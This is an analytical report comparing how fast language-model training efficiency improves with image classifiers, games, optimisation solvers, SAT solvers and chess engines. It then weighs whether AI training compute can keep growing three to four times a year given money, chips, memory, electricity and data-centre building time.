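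As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for about $73 of computing, compared with roughly $43,000 in 2019. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of about 6 in that 600-fold fall. The remaining 100-fold fall over seven years works out to 1.9 times a year, the same as Patel and Han's rate, although it includes optimisations that don't reduce FLOP. Byrnes splits the 100 into factors of 8 from data, 5 from the learning method and 2.5 from optimisations.

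### Magic's tenfold gain

One recent result doesn't fit easily with slow progress at fixed compute. Magic, which develops coding models, reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (September 2026) that its recipe is more than 10 times as efficient as those of the leading open models. In the company's own tests, a model trained with it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about a fiftieth of the FLOP. The run took around half of GPT-3's training compute and cost about $0.5 million. Magic then used ten times as much compute to train a model that clearly outperformed all the open base models the company tested.

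Magic used far less compute than its rivals, so growing compute can't explain the gain. The company attributes it to tens of changes in architecture, optimizer, training objective and data, whose effects multiplied, rather than to one or two large innovations. Gundlach and colleagues did not find this pattern in their small ablations.

Part of the gap may reflect different aims. Developers of open models often train on far more data than the compute-optimal amount. By the Chinchilla formula, a model with 100 times the optimal ratio of data to parameters needs about five times as much compute to reach the same loss. Even if DeepSeek had trained at that ratio, a tenfold gap would remain. Magic also chose its data to suit programming and AI research, and gave lower priority to subjects such as local news and sport. Its advantage over DeepSeek V4 Pro varied with the type of text, from 45-fold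 on research papers and 48-fold on private code to 127-fold on mathematical reasoning.

Magic's comparison is with open models, and closed labs may already have found many of the same improvements. Magic infers from published results that two newer models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark, are 2.5 and 3.3 times as efficient as Kimi K2. Magic's result is good evidence that much larger gains at fixed compute are possible, but it doesn't separate the contribution of the data from that of the model.

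### How compute growth raises measured efficiency

If some gains depend on scale, the growth rates of compute and efficiency aren't independent. Suppose the efficiency gain over an old method is h × Cᵏ, where C is training compute, h rises as researchers find better methods, and k describes how strongly the gain depends on scale. Effective compute is then h × C¹⁺ᵏ. In the comparison with LSTMs, k is about 0.35. If training compute grows by a factor of 4.1 each year, measured efficiency grows by a factor of 4.1^0.35, or about 1.6, even if researchers find no better methods.

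The measured rate of efficiency growth also depends on which older design is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers with mixture of experts. The efficiency of these models grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but doesn't grow at all relative to dense Transformers if mixture of experts is worth a constant factor of 2. A fast historical rate measured against an obsolete design is therefore weak evidence of how fast current designs are improving.

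Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' study to separate the two effects. With training compute growing as it did, efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every 7 months (about 3.3-fold a year). If every run had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have risen only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months (about 1.9-fold a year).

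On Forethought's figures, effective compute would grow at most 1.9-fold a year if training compute stopped growing. If algorithmic efficiency improved independently of training compute, effective compute would still grow 3.3-fold a year in that case, and about 13-fold a year while training compute grows fourfold. Even 1.9-fold is too high as a forecast for model design, because almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to Transformers, which can't be repeated.

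Patel and Han's figure of 1.9 times a year is a better guide to progress at fixed compute, because it measures gains over a Transformer and most of those gains came from data. Ho also notes that capabilities improved in the year before his 2026 newsletter even though training compute grew little. He thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent methods do. Slower growth in training compute would therefore probably slow efficiency gains without ending them, and it would slow gains from model design more than gains from data.

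## How language models compare with other AI domains and other software

Researchers have measured progress in many kinds of software, from image classifiers to chess programs, but some report it as doubling times and others as solving times or ratings. Most of these figures can be converted into the factor by which the computing needed for a fixed task falls each year. For language models, Ho and colleagues' central estimate of this factor is about 3.

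### Image recognition

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) trained newer image classifiers until they matched the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 model, on the ImageNet test. This meant including the correct label among their top five guesses for 79.1% of images. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to do this, so the compute needed fell by a factor of 1.7 a year. It made 22 times fewer passes through the training images, and each pass took half the compute. The compute needed to match ResNet-50, a more accurate classifier from 2015, fell almost as fast, by a factor of 1.6 a year.

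These figures depend on details of the training runs. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and counting only those 62 would cut the gain from 44-fold to 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that sets the size of training steps in the newer models, which often raised those models' measured efficiency two- to fourfold.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) found a higher rate than Hernandez and Brown in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, where they fitted a formula to published results for many image classifiers. The compute needed for a given accuracy halves every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months, so efficiency grows 2.5 times a year, with a range of 1.4 to 8. They think Hernandez and Brown's rate is lower partly because AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target. By their calculation, the compute needed to label 60% of images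 correctly on the first guess halves every 7.7 months, but the compute needed for 88% halves every 20 days. The second rate would mean efficiency growing about 250,000 times a year, which reflects the method's weakness at hard targets more than progress in vision.

The range for vision overlaps heavily with the range of 1.8 to 6.3 times a year for language models, so these studies don't show that language models have improved faster. Vision may be ahead in model design. Hernandez and Brown trained all their models on the same ImageNet images, so their estimate of 1.7 times a year leaves out gains from better data. In Patel and Han's small experiments with language models, better recipes alone raised efficiency only 1.24 times a year, although those experiments started in 2019, when Transformers were already standard.

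### Reinforcement learning and games

Hernandez and Brown found faster gains in games, but over very short periods. About a year after AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero matched its Go play with an eighth of the compute. OpenAI retrained its system for the video game Dota 2 with a fifth of the compute after two months. Repeating that gain every two months would reduce the compute needed by a factor of more than 15,000 in a year. In both cases one research group was improving its own recent system, so Hernandez and Brown don't treat these rates as comparable with the seven-year trend in vision.

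*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) covers many more algorithms, but it uses published training curves to compare how many samples they needed to reach the same score. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by acting in an environment such as a game, and each step gives it one sample. Sample efficiency improved by a factor of 1.6 to 2.3 per year on Atari video games. On simulated control tasks, it improved by a factor of 1.4 to 5.3 per year when programs received exact positions and speeds, and by a factor of 2.5 to 8 when they worked from images.

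A program can often learn from fewer samples by doing more computation on each one, so compute efficiency may have improved more slowly than sample efficiency. Sample efficiency still matters where samples are hard to collect, as they are for physical robots. Neither source gives a long-run rate for the compute needed in reinforcement learning.

### Solvers for planning problems

Companies use linear programming to plan production, transport and energy supply. A linear program minimises or maximises a quantity, such as cost, subject to linear constraints. In a mixed-integer program, some variables must be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft to assign to a route, and this usually makes the problem much harder. Commercial solvers for both have existed for decades, and researchers can run old versions on new computers.

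In the best-known result for mixed-integer programs, solvers improved about as fast as vision models. With hardware held fixed, they doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years on a set of 1,892 problems, which is a 1.9-fold speedup per year. Hernandez and Brown, who cite this result, point out that Robert Bixby designed the benchmark and did the analysis while running Gurobi, a solver company, and so had an incentive to show rapid progress.

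Koch, Berthold and colleagues found much slower progress than Bixby in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022), which covers a period that overlaps with his by about a decade. They ran solvers from about 2001 and about 2020 on the same modern computer and compared the fastest old solver with the fastest new one on each problem. The new solvers were about 50 times faster on mixed-integer programs and about 9 times faster on linear programs, or 1.22 and 1.12 times faster each year. Computers became about 20 times faster over the same period, or 1.16 times faster each year.

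The 50-fold gain covers only problems that the old solvers could finish within a day. On one standard set of 240 problems, the old solvers failed on 149, while the new ones solved those in an average of 104 seconds. Koch and colleagues show that the overall speed-up depends almost entirely on how an analyst scores the failures. It is 37-fold with a one-hour time limit and no penalty, but 8,125-fold with a 24-hour limit and a hundredfold penalty for each failure. Even an 8,125-fold speed-up over 20 years is only 1.6 times a year, well below the estimate for language models.

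### SAT solvers and chess engines

A SAT solver looks for a way to make a logical formula true by setting each of its variables to true or false. Engineers use such solvers to check chip designs, among other things. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared three modern solvers running on a computer from 1999 with three solvers from 1996 to 2003 running on a computer from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes per problem.

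| Solvers | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Modern (2016–2019) | 77, 98 and 106 solved | 188, 190 and 195 solved |
| Old (1996–2003) | 37, 48 and 73 solved | 71, 76 and 93 solved |

The modern solvers on the old computer did slightly better, solving 94 of the 200 problems on average, compared with 80 for the old solvers on the new computer. Counting problems that at least one of the three solvers in each set could solve, both sets solved 124. Two decades of better algorithms therefore helped about as much as two decades of better hardware. Koch and colleagues measured a 20-fold hardware gain, starting from a Pentium III about twice as fast as the one in this test. If the gain here was 20- to 40-fold, the algorithms improved by a factor of 1.16 to 1.2 a year.

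SAT solvers improved at a similar rate in competitions. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, compared the best times on industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in consecutive competitions between 2007 and 2011. Solving times fell 19% a year on average, a 1.24-fold annual speedup, though Grace's summary of all the competition results gives a slower range of 5% to 15% a year.

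Researchers measure chess programs in Elo points, a rating based on wins and losses, so the yearly growth in software efficiency has to be estimated indirectly. Grace found that the best programs gained about 50 points a year for four decades, with hardware responsible for roughly half. If software contributed as much as hardware, it improved efficiency by about as much as computer speed grew, which is 1.4 times a year if speed doubled every two years. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a later study by Tom Adamczewski in which hardware mattered about twice as much as software, which would lower the software factor to 1.2.

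Comparing engines on similar hardware gives a somewhat higher rate. The best engine in a 2013 rating list scored 256 points above the best of 2006. Chess programmers commonly say that doubling processor speed adds 60 points, which would make this gain equivalent to processors getting 1.5 times faster each year. Grace's estimate of 0 to 30 points per doubling would make it at least 2.3 times. Nearly all of the improvement came in one jump in 2008, when a new version of the engine Rybka appeared, so seven years is a short period for estimating a trend.

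Some of Grace's other cases don't convert to a yearly multiple. For example, the largest number that mathematicians had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year, but they also used far more computing for each record. Physics simulations, by contrast, do convert more easily. A 2004 report that Grace quotes credits algorithms with a ten-million-fold speed-up in simulating simple models of magnetic materials between 1970 and 1995, or 1.9 times a year. The report argued for funding large simulations, so it probably featured fields with unusually fast progress.

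### A survey of textbook algorithms

All these fields attracted attention partly because progress in them was easy to see. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, tried to avoid this bias by collecting every family of exact algorithms identified as important in at least one of 57 textbooks. Algorithms in the same family solve the same problem, such as sorting a list. They found 113 families and calculated how much faster each had become from the number of steps needed in the worst case.

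About half the families had improved little or not at all. The median family improved by 6% a year for inputs of a thousand items, 15% for a million and 28% for a billion. But 14% of families improved more than 11-fold a year, faster than nearly all estimates for language models. In these families, the number of steps in the first algorithm typically grew exponentially with the size of the input, and researchers later found an algorithm where it grew much more slowly. Nobody would have run the first algorithm on a million items, so the theoretical gain doesn't measure savings that users experienced.

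| Field | Period | Factor per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 2012–2023 | 3 | Ho and colleagues |
| Image recognition | 2012–2019 | 1.7 | Hernandez and Brown |
| Image recognition | From 2012 | 2.5 | Erdil and Besiroglu |
| Atari games (samples only) | To 2021 | 1.6–2.3 | Dorner |
| Mixed-integer programming | 21 years to about 2012 | 1.9 | Hernandez and Brown |
| Mixed-integer programming | 2001–2020 | 1.22 | Koch and colleagues |
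| Linear programming | 2001–2020 | 1.12 | Koch and colleagues |
| SAT solving | 2007–2011 | 1.24 | Grace |
| SAT solving | About 2000–2019 | 1.16–1.2 | Calculated from Fichte and colleagues |
| Chess | Four decades to 2013 | About 1.4 | Calculated from Grace |
| Magnetic simulations | 1970–1995 | 1.9 | Grace |
| Median textbook algorithm, a million items | Since its discovery | 1.15 | Sherry and Thompson |

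Language models have therefore improved faster than most other software, and their lead over solvers since 2001 is too large for the choice of scoring rule to explain. Their lead over the fastest cases is less certain. The solver studies compare programs on the same problems and the same computer, so the closest equivalent is Patel and Han's estimate of 1.9 times a year for language models trained with a fixed amount of compute. Bixby's benchmark and the magnetic simulations both matched that rate for more than 20 years. Outside software, OpenAI lists a doubling time of 10 months for DNA sequencing, or 2.3 times a year.

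### Growth in computing

AI's lead is much clearer in the growth of computing. The computing used in the largest AI training runs has grown 4- to 5-fold a year. Record factoring attempts are a good comparison because each is one large calculation, and researchers can use as much computing on it as they can get. According to Grace, the processor time for these records rose about 10,000-fold in the two decades after 1990, or 1.6-fold a year.

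Scientific supercomputers grew at a similar pace. The TOP500 list ranks them by speed on a standard linear-algebra test. Titan, the fastest in November 2012, reached 17.6 petaflops (1.76 × 10¹⁶ operations a second). El Capitan, the fastest in November 2024, reached 1,742 petaflops, a 99-fold increase in 12 years, or 1.5 times a year. Part of AI's faster growth comes from longer training runs, but the speed of the hardware used for the largest runs also grew about 2.6 to 3.6 times a year. AI developers have also moved to less precise numbers, which chips process faster, while the TOP500 test requires 64-bit precision.

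Solvers have used even less of the available growth in computing. In 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used graphics processors (GPUs), the chips behind most AI training. The reason is that GPUs suit dense tables of numbers, while the tables that describe planning problems are mostly zeros. Several linear-programming solvers now run on GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Optimization Software* (Mittelmann, 2019), a set of slides updated in March 2026. On 65 test problems, the fastest of these took 21 seconds on average with an Nvidia H100, while the fastest solver on an ordinary processor took 25.

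The computing and money that go into improving software are much harder to compare. According to Hernandez and Brown, private investment in AI startups, public offerings and acquisitions together rose about fivefold between 2012 and 2018, or 1.3 times a year. Koch and colleagues and Fichte and colleagues give no budgets for the solvers they tested, and Grace mostly collected data on results because effort is harder to measure. The evidence on other fields is anecdotal. Two programmers wrote the first version of Gurobi in nine months, and Robert Houdart developed Houdini, the top chess engine of 2013, alone, with some fans donating hardware for tests. AI laboratories now spend billions of dollars a year on experiments, but these sources can't show how much faster their budgets have grown than those in other fields.

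### Possible explanations for the lead

Money and staff are an obvious explanation, but it is hard to test without budget figures for other fields. Small teams kept improving chess programs for decades, so steady progress doesn't require a budget like OpenAI's, though a larger budget may have made AI's progress faster. The economist Robin Hanson suggests in *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* that good ideas for algorithms may always be plentiful, but that researchers can explore many of them only when computers become fast enough.

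If Hanson's explanation is right, algorithms for computers that do many operations at once should now advance faster than algorithms for computers that do one at a time, because the first kind of computer has kept improving while the second has improved slowly in recent years. The fast progress in AI and slow progress in linear programming fit this prediction, but they are only two cases, and parallel computing also attracted much more money, which could explain the difference.

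Another explanation is that AI is at an early stage, when large improvements are easier to find. Studies of CPLEX, another commercial solver, support this. Its speed on mixed-integer programs rose 12-fold between 1997 and 2002, or 1.6 times a year, but only 4.7-fold over the next ten years, or 1.2 times a year. Progress on linear programming slowed as well. Algorithms sped it up roughly a thousandfold between 1987 and 2001, but Gurobi reported "little progress since 2004" in 2017 slides. Sherry and Thompson found that researchers improved 34% of known families of textbook algorithms in the 1970s and a smaller share in each later decade.

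Chess doesn't fit this pattern, since its ratings rose steadily from the 1960s until about 2008. The age of a field is also hard to define. Machine learning was one of Grace's six domains in 2013, when gains in its accuracy were diminishing steeply. AI Impacts, which republished the findings, notes that machine learning has generally progressed more since then. AI's fast period therefore began with deep learning, decades after researchers built the first neural networks. A new approach could restart progress in another old field too.

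The choice of benchmark can change the measured rate of progress as much as the choice of field. Grace includes a set of SAT problems that another researcher picked to show how quickly solvers had improved. The time to solve one of them fell from 40.66 seconds in 1994 to 0.02 seconds in 2001, a gain of 3 times a year. That is the same rate as for language models and far above the 1.24 times a year from competitions, though it is unclear how much of it came from faster hardware. Language-model benchmarks are subject to similar selection, since researchers tend to keep using tests on which models are improving.

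Developers can also tune their software to a test. In 2025 Huawei's solver OptVerse averaged 117 seconds on a standard set of mixed-integer problems, ahead of COPT at 133. Mittelmann then shuffled the rows and columns of the same problems, which doesn't change the mathematics, and ran newer versions of both solvers. OptVerse took 173 seconds and COPT took 101. OptVerse may have been tuned to the earlier arrangement, though the new versions could also have differed in quality.

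Disputes over benchmarks have also interrupted the record of solver progress. In 2018 Gurobi advertised its results on 99 of the 240 benchmark problems and later apologised. The owners of CPLEX and a third major solver, Xpress, then withdrew from Mittelmann's tests. Mittelmann's later tables cover different solvers and computers, so they can't extend the trend that Koch and colleagues measured up to 2020. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cautions that such benchmarks represent only a small fraction of real problems.

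The best-supported explanation is that better algorithms give larger speedups on larger tasks. Suppose an old algorithm takes n² steps for n items and a new one takes n log₂ n. The new algorithm is 100 times as fast for a thousand items, 50,000 times for a million and 33 million times for a billion. If users doubled the size of their problems every year, the new algorithm's speedup would nearly double every year too, without further research.

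Solvers have also improved more on harder and larger problems. Between 1997 and 2002, CPLEX became 12 times as fast on mixed-integer programs overall, but 528 times as fast on those that had taken the old version more than 27 hours. The larger gain equals 3.5 times a year, slightly faster than the central estimate for language models. Part of the difference arises because researchers picked the harder problems for being slow with the old version. Choosing problems by size is fairer, and speed on linear programs with more than 500,000 constraints still rose over 20-fold in four years, compared with 2.3-fold on average.

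AI training runs have grown rapidly, while researchers keep the planning problems in solver tests fixed so that they can compare versions. Some of AI's lead in efficiency therefore comes from its growth in compute. At fixed compute, language models still improve faster than solvers have since 2001, but about as fast as mixed-integer solvers did during the two decades of Bixby's benchmark.

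## Whether compute can keep growing three to four times a year

How long compute can keep growing three to four times a year depends on whether we mean the largest training run, one company's chips or all the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates a different growth rate for each.

| What is growing | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Largest language-model training runs | Since 2020 | 5 |
| OpenAI's computing capacity | End of 2023 to end of 2025 | About 4 |
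| World's stock of AI computing power | 2025 | About 3 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5 |

The compute used in training runs can grow faster than a developer's stock of chips only if the runs use a larger share of those chips or last longer. That stock can grow faster than the world's only if the developer acquires a larger share of all chips. Increasing the world's total requires money, chip factories, memory, electricity and time to build data centres.

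### Larger shares and longer runs

Suppose the largest training run uses 2% of the world's AI computing power. If the run grows 5 times a year and the power of new chips grows 2.5 times, the run's share doubles every year and reaches 64% after five years, when it can't double again. With fourfold growth in the run, the share would reach only 21% after five years, and with threefold growth 5%.

Two per cent is about right for a training run that had kept to the fivefold trend. Starting from GPT-3, that trend gives 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP in December 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the world had about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. If that stock tripled again in 2026, it could do about 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP a year at 40% utilisation, and the run would use 1.8% of that.

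Real runs appear to be much smaller. Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large pretraining run will use 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 0.25% of the same total. That share could double every year for more than eight years before reaching 100%, so the world's supply of chips won't directly limit the largest run for some time.

A developer's own supply of compute is a tighter limit. GPT-4.5's final run took about 6% of what OpenAI spent on compute in 2024. If OpenAI's largest run grew fivefold a year and its total compute fourfold, the largest run's share would take more than nine years to reach 50%. If total compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, the share would reach 50% in about three years. Research experiments and serving customers also require chips. S&P Global (2026) forecasts that revenue from infrastructure for running models will overtake revenue from training infrastructure in 2027.

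OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to increase their computing faster than the world total because they started with a small share of the world's chips. OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Its power use grew threefold a year, and its computing grew fourfold because chips improved. The company's internal forecast for 2027 is "low double-digit" gigawatts. If that means 12 GW, its power use would grow 2.5-fold a year, and its computing about 3.3-fold if chips keep improving at the same rate.

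Together the two companies had 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, they start at 20%, and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's stock triples each year. Their share doubles in two and a half years and passes 80% within five. If the world's stock grows only 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent chip sales, they would hold all of it in about three and a half years. After that, neither could keep growing fourfold a year without taking chips from the other.

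Longer training runs can't sustain the growth in compute for long. Run length has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate a four-month run would become a twelve-month run in a little over three years. Fast algorithmic progress gives developers a good reason to stop lengthening runs well before then. Without longer runs, training compute would have grown about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold.

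### Money

If a frontier training run costs $1 billion today and the cost keeps growing 3.5 times a year, it will reach $150 billion in four years. The starting figure is realistic, since Nesov's 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would cost about $2 billion at $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation.

Slower growth is much cheaper. With performance per dollar growing 1.49 times a year, fourfold annual growth in compute multiplies the cost of a run by about 2.7 each year, and threefold growth multiplies it by about 2. After four years, the $1 billion run would cost $52 billion with fourfold growth and $16 billion with threefold growth.

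A developer also has to pay for the research behind a training run. OpenAI's final training runs took about 10% of its R&D compute spending in 2024. At that ratio, a $150 billion run would imply a total R&D compute budget of $1.5 trillion, about twice what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft combined expect to spend on all capital investment in 2026. A $16 billion run would imply a budget of $160 billion, four times Anthropic's annualized spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A company whose revenue keeps growing quickly could plausibly spend $160 billion, but a $150 billion run would have to take a far larger share of the R&D compute budget than 10%.

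Spending has so far kept rising. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that those four companies spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Their planned spending for the full year rose from about $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $740 billion in October. Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027.

Even at $1 trillion, spending would grow more slowly in 2027, by about 37% compared with roughly 70% a year since 2024. If chips keep improving at the recent rate, that would buy about twice as much new computing power as in 2026, instead of 2.5 times as much. The companies' first plans for 2026 were too low, though, and the same could happen with 2027.

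The four companies can no longer pay for much more growth from their own income. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after operating costs and capital investment, was $62 billion over the twelve months to September, down 70% from a year earlier. It was negative in the third quarter for Amazon, Google and Meta. Google alone had committed to $924 billion of future purchases.

They are borrowing more as a result. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in the *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) that AI financing is becoming "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", so that trouble in one part of the financial system is more likely to spread to others. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over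 twice as much as in 2025, and puts their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments above $4 trillion. The Bank also expects the industry to need still more financing in 2027, and thinks those commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue.

Investors had already become more nervous. Nvidia's shares fell 47.5% between 6 October and 20 November, according to *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026), although AI shares had partly recovered by the time the Bank published its report. Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money by selling shares, and they may make lenders more cautious. They don't stop construction directly, and at the end of October the four companies had barely changed their plans.

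The best evidence that lenders will keep funding compute is their financing of Anthropic's expansion, which Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* (2026) describes. Investors committed nearly $50 billion of debt to a plan that Anthropic had announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. About $34.5 billion of this pays for more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips (TPUs). A separate company borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of that $30 billion pays 5.75% interest. The other $4.5 billion, which Broadcom does not back, is repaid last and pays 8.5%.

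Epoch AI concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Anthropic's financing shows that lenders will accept some direct risk on the company, but most of the money depended on a stronger company's guarantee, and Broadcom and Google can't guarantee unlimited amounts. Investors also made these commitments before the autumn sell-off. The Information, by contrast, says capital is already the main bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that 1 GW of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, and puts the total investment needed by 2030 at close to $7 trillion. Both views could be correct for different companies, since smaller cloud providers may struggle to borrow on the terms Anthropic can get with Google's help.

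Growth is harder to sustain for the world as a whole. Even with chips improving at that rate, the world has to spend about 1.7 times as much on them each year for the computing power it adds annually to grow 2.5-fold a year. Investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output. After four years it would have to be eight times as high, or about 8% of world output. If the computing power added each year were to grow fourfold annually instead, investment would have to reach about half of world output after four years.

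Epoch AI argues that once the leading developers use most of the world's chips, their compute can keep growing fourfold a year only if AI itself greatly speeds up economic growth. Compute would still grow without such a boom. If spending stayed level and hardware kept improving at its recent pace, each year's new chips would provide 1.49 times as much computing power as the previous year's.

### Chips and memory

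Sales of new computing power grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown an average of 2.5-fold a year since 2024. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI notes that they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips, which hadn't appeared in the company's sales figures by July 2026. Meanwhile, Broadcom shipped Google TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter, double the previous quarter's total, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

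Buyers wanted more chips than they could get. The price of renting one had risen about 30% by May 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits and outages because the company's servers couldn't keep up with demand.

An AI chip needs processor silicon, high-bandwidth memory (stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor) and advanced packaging to join the two. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, projected that memory and packaging would limit growth in chip production to about 1.65 times a year until the end of 2027. With chip efficiency also growing 1.35 times a year, total computing power would grow about 2.2 times a year. Sales have grown somewhat faster than that, so manufacturers have expanded production or improved their chips faster than Dean projected.

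The latest evidence on memory comes from *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a second-hand summary of a talk by the chip analyst Dylan Patel. According to the summary, he expects an "enormous incoming memory crunch" and considers memory and processor chips a greater constraint than electricity through 2030. This is consistent with the rise in rental prices, but the rise could equally reflect a shortage of finished data centres.

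Factories for the processors themselves may become the limit later in the decade. Production of AI chips could grow quickly at first because it used so little of the available capacity, at most 3% of the relevant advanced production lines at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in 2023, by Dean's estimate. In May 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed that AI used about 15% of the world's chip-making capacity. If AI chip production grew 1.65 times a year from there and total capacity didn't grow, AI would use all of it by early 2029. If capacity grew 15% a year, AI would use all of it by the second half of 2030.

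AI companies can't in practice take every production line, because phones and other computers need chips too. Once they have taken all they can, growth would depend on new factories, so Dean expects production to grow only about 1.25 times a year after 2027. Combined with his estimate of chip efficiency gains, this means new computing power would grow about 1.7 times a year. A training run that grew fourfold a year would then have to more than double its share of new chips every year.

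### Power and building time

At the start of 2026 the world's AI chips needed more than 10 GW of electricity, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). If compute grows 2.5 times a year and compute per watt improves by a third a year, as it did at OpenAI, demand for electricity grows 1.9 times a year. It would pass 60 GW by the end of 2028 and 120 GW a year later.

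Patel thinks the United States can add 20 GW a year, from gas plants, restarted nuclear reactors and improvements to the grid. If half the world's AI capacity were in the United States, as Epoch AI assumes in one projection, AI there would need about 16 GW of new supply in 2028 and 29 GW in 2029. On those figures, electricity could support 2.5-fold growth for about two more years, if other users needed little of the new supply.

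Supplying enough power for a single training run is a separate difficulty, because developers prefer to keep its chips close together. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that, if growth continues, the largest system in June 2030 will have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 GW of power. No industrial site has ever used that much. Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute, expect the largest training run of 2030 to draw between 4 and 16 GW. Developers could spread such a run across several sites, but they have so far demonstrated this only on a smaller scale.

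The computing capacity of the largest single data centre has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. This is slower than the fivefold yearly trend for training runs but within the range of three to four. Errors in the individual estimates mean the rate could be anywhere from 2.3 to 5.1. The largest data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of about 1.5 million H100 chips. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger until the second half of 2027, and expects Meta's Hyperion to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028.

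Colossus 2 could complete a run of 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, Nesov's estimate, in about a month at 40% utilisation with 16-bit arithmetic. The fivefold trend gives 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP for December 2026, which would take Colossus 2 seven months. By January 2028 the trend reaches about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which would take Hyperion 16 months. Using 8-bit arithmetic could halve these times. Runs that follow the fivefold trend would soon be too large for any single site, but if runs are as small as Nesov believes, developers have plenty of room to expand them.

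A 1 GW data centre takes about two years to build, so much of the capacity that will open by the end of 2028 must already be under construction or start soon. If investors cut back because of the autumn sell-off, it would affect the largest sites mainly in 2028 and 2029. Local opposition could delay projects sooner. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) links an early-November fall in share prices to midterm voters' support for limits on data centres. Microsoft had already cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

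Epoch AI's 2025 paper *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives building time as the main reason to expect slower growth. The more a company invests in compute, the longer it takes to overcome the obstacles it runs into.

| What expansion requires | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million–$1 billion | About 6 months |
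| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Investors don't know how much money a larger model will make, so the argument assumes that they expand in steps and wait for results before paying for the next one. Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that amount was growing about 2.2 times a year. At that pace it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer waits would delay that until around 2035.

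Events in 2026 have mostly contradicted the financial half of this argument. OpenAI planned to triple its spending on compute that year, faster than the earlier trend, and lenders paid for much of Anthropic's expansion before its revenue took off. The late deliveries to Microsoft and the pause in record-breaking sites until late 2027 support the physical half. Companies can sometimes build much faster than usual, as when xAI finished the first Colossus data centre in 122 days, but this is harder with power plants and chip factories.

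### How the forecasts have fared

The best-known study of the limits is Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030*, from August 2024. Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year, given the likely supply of electricity, chips and training data. It also considered the "latency wall", the limit set by the minimum time each training step takes, however many chips share the work. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times its estimate for GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030.

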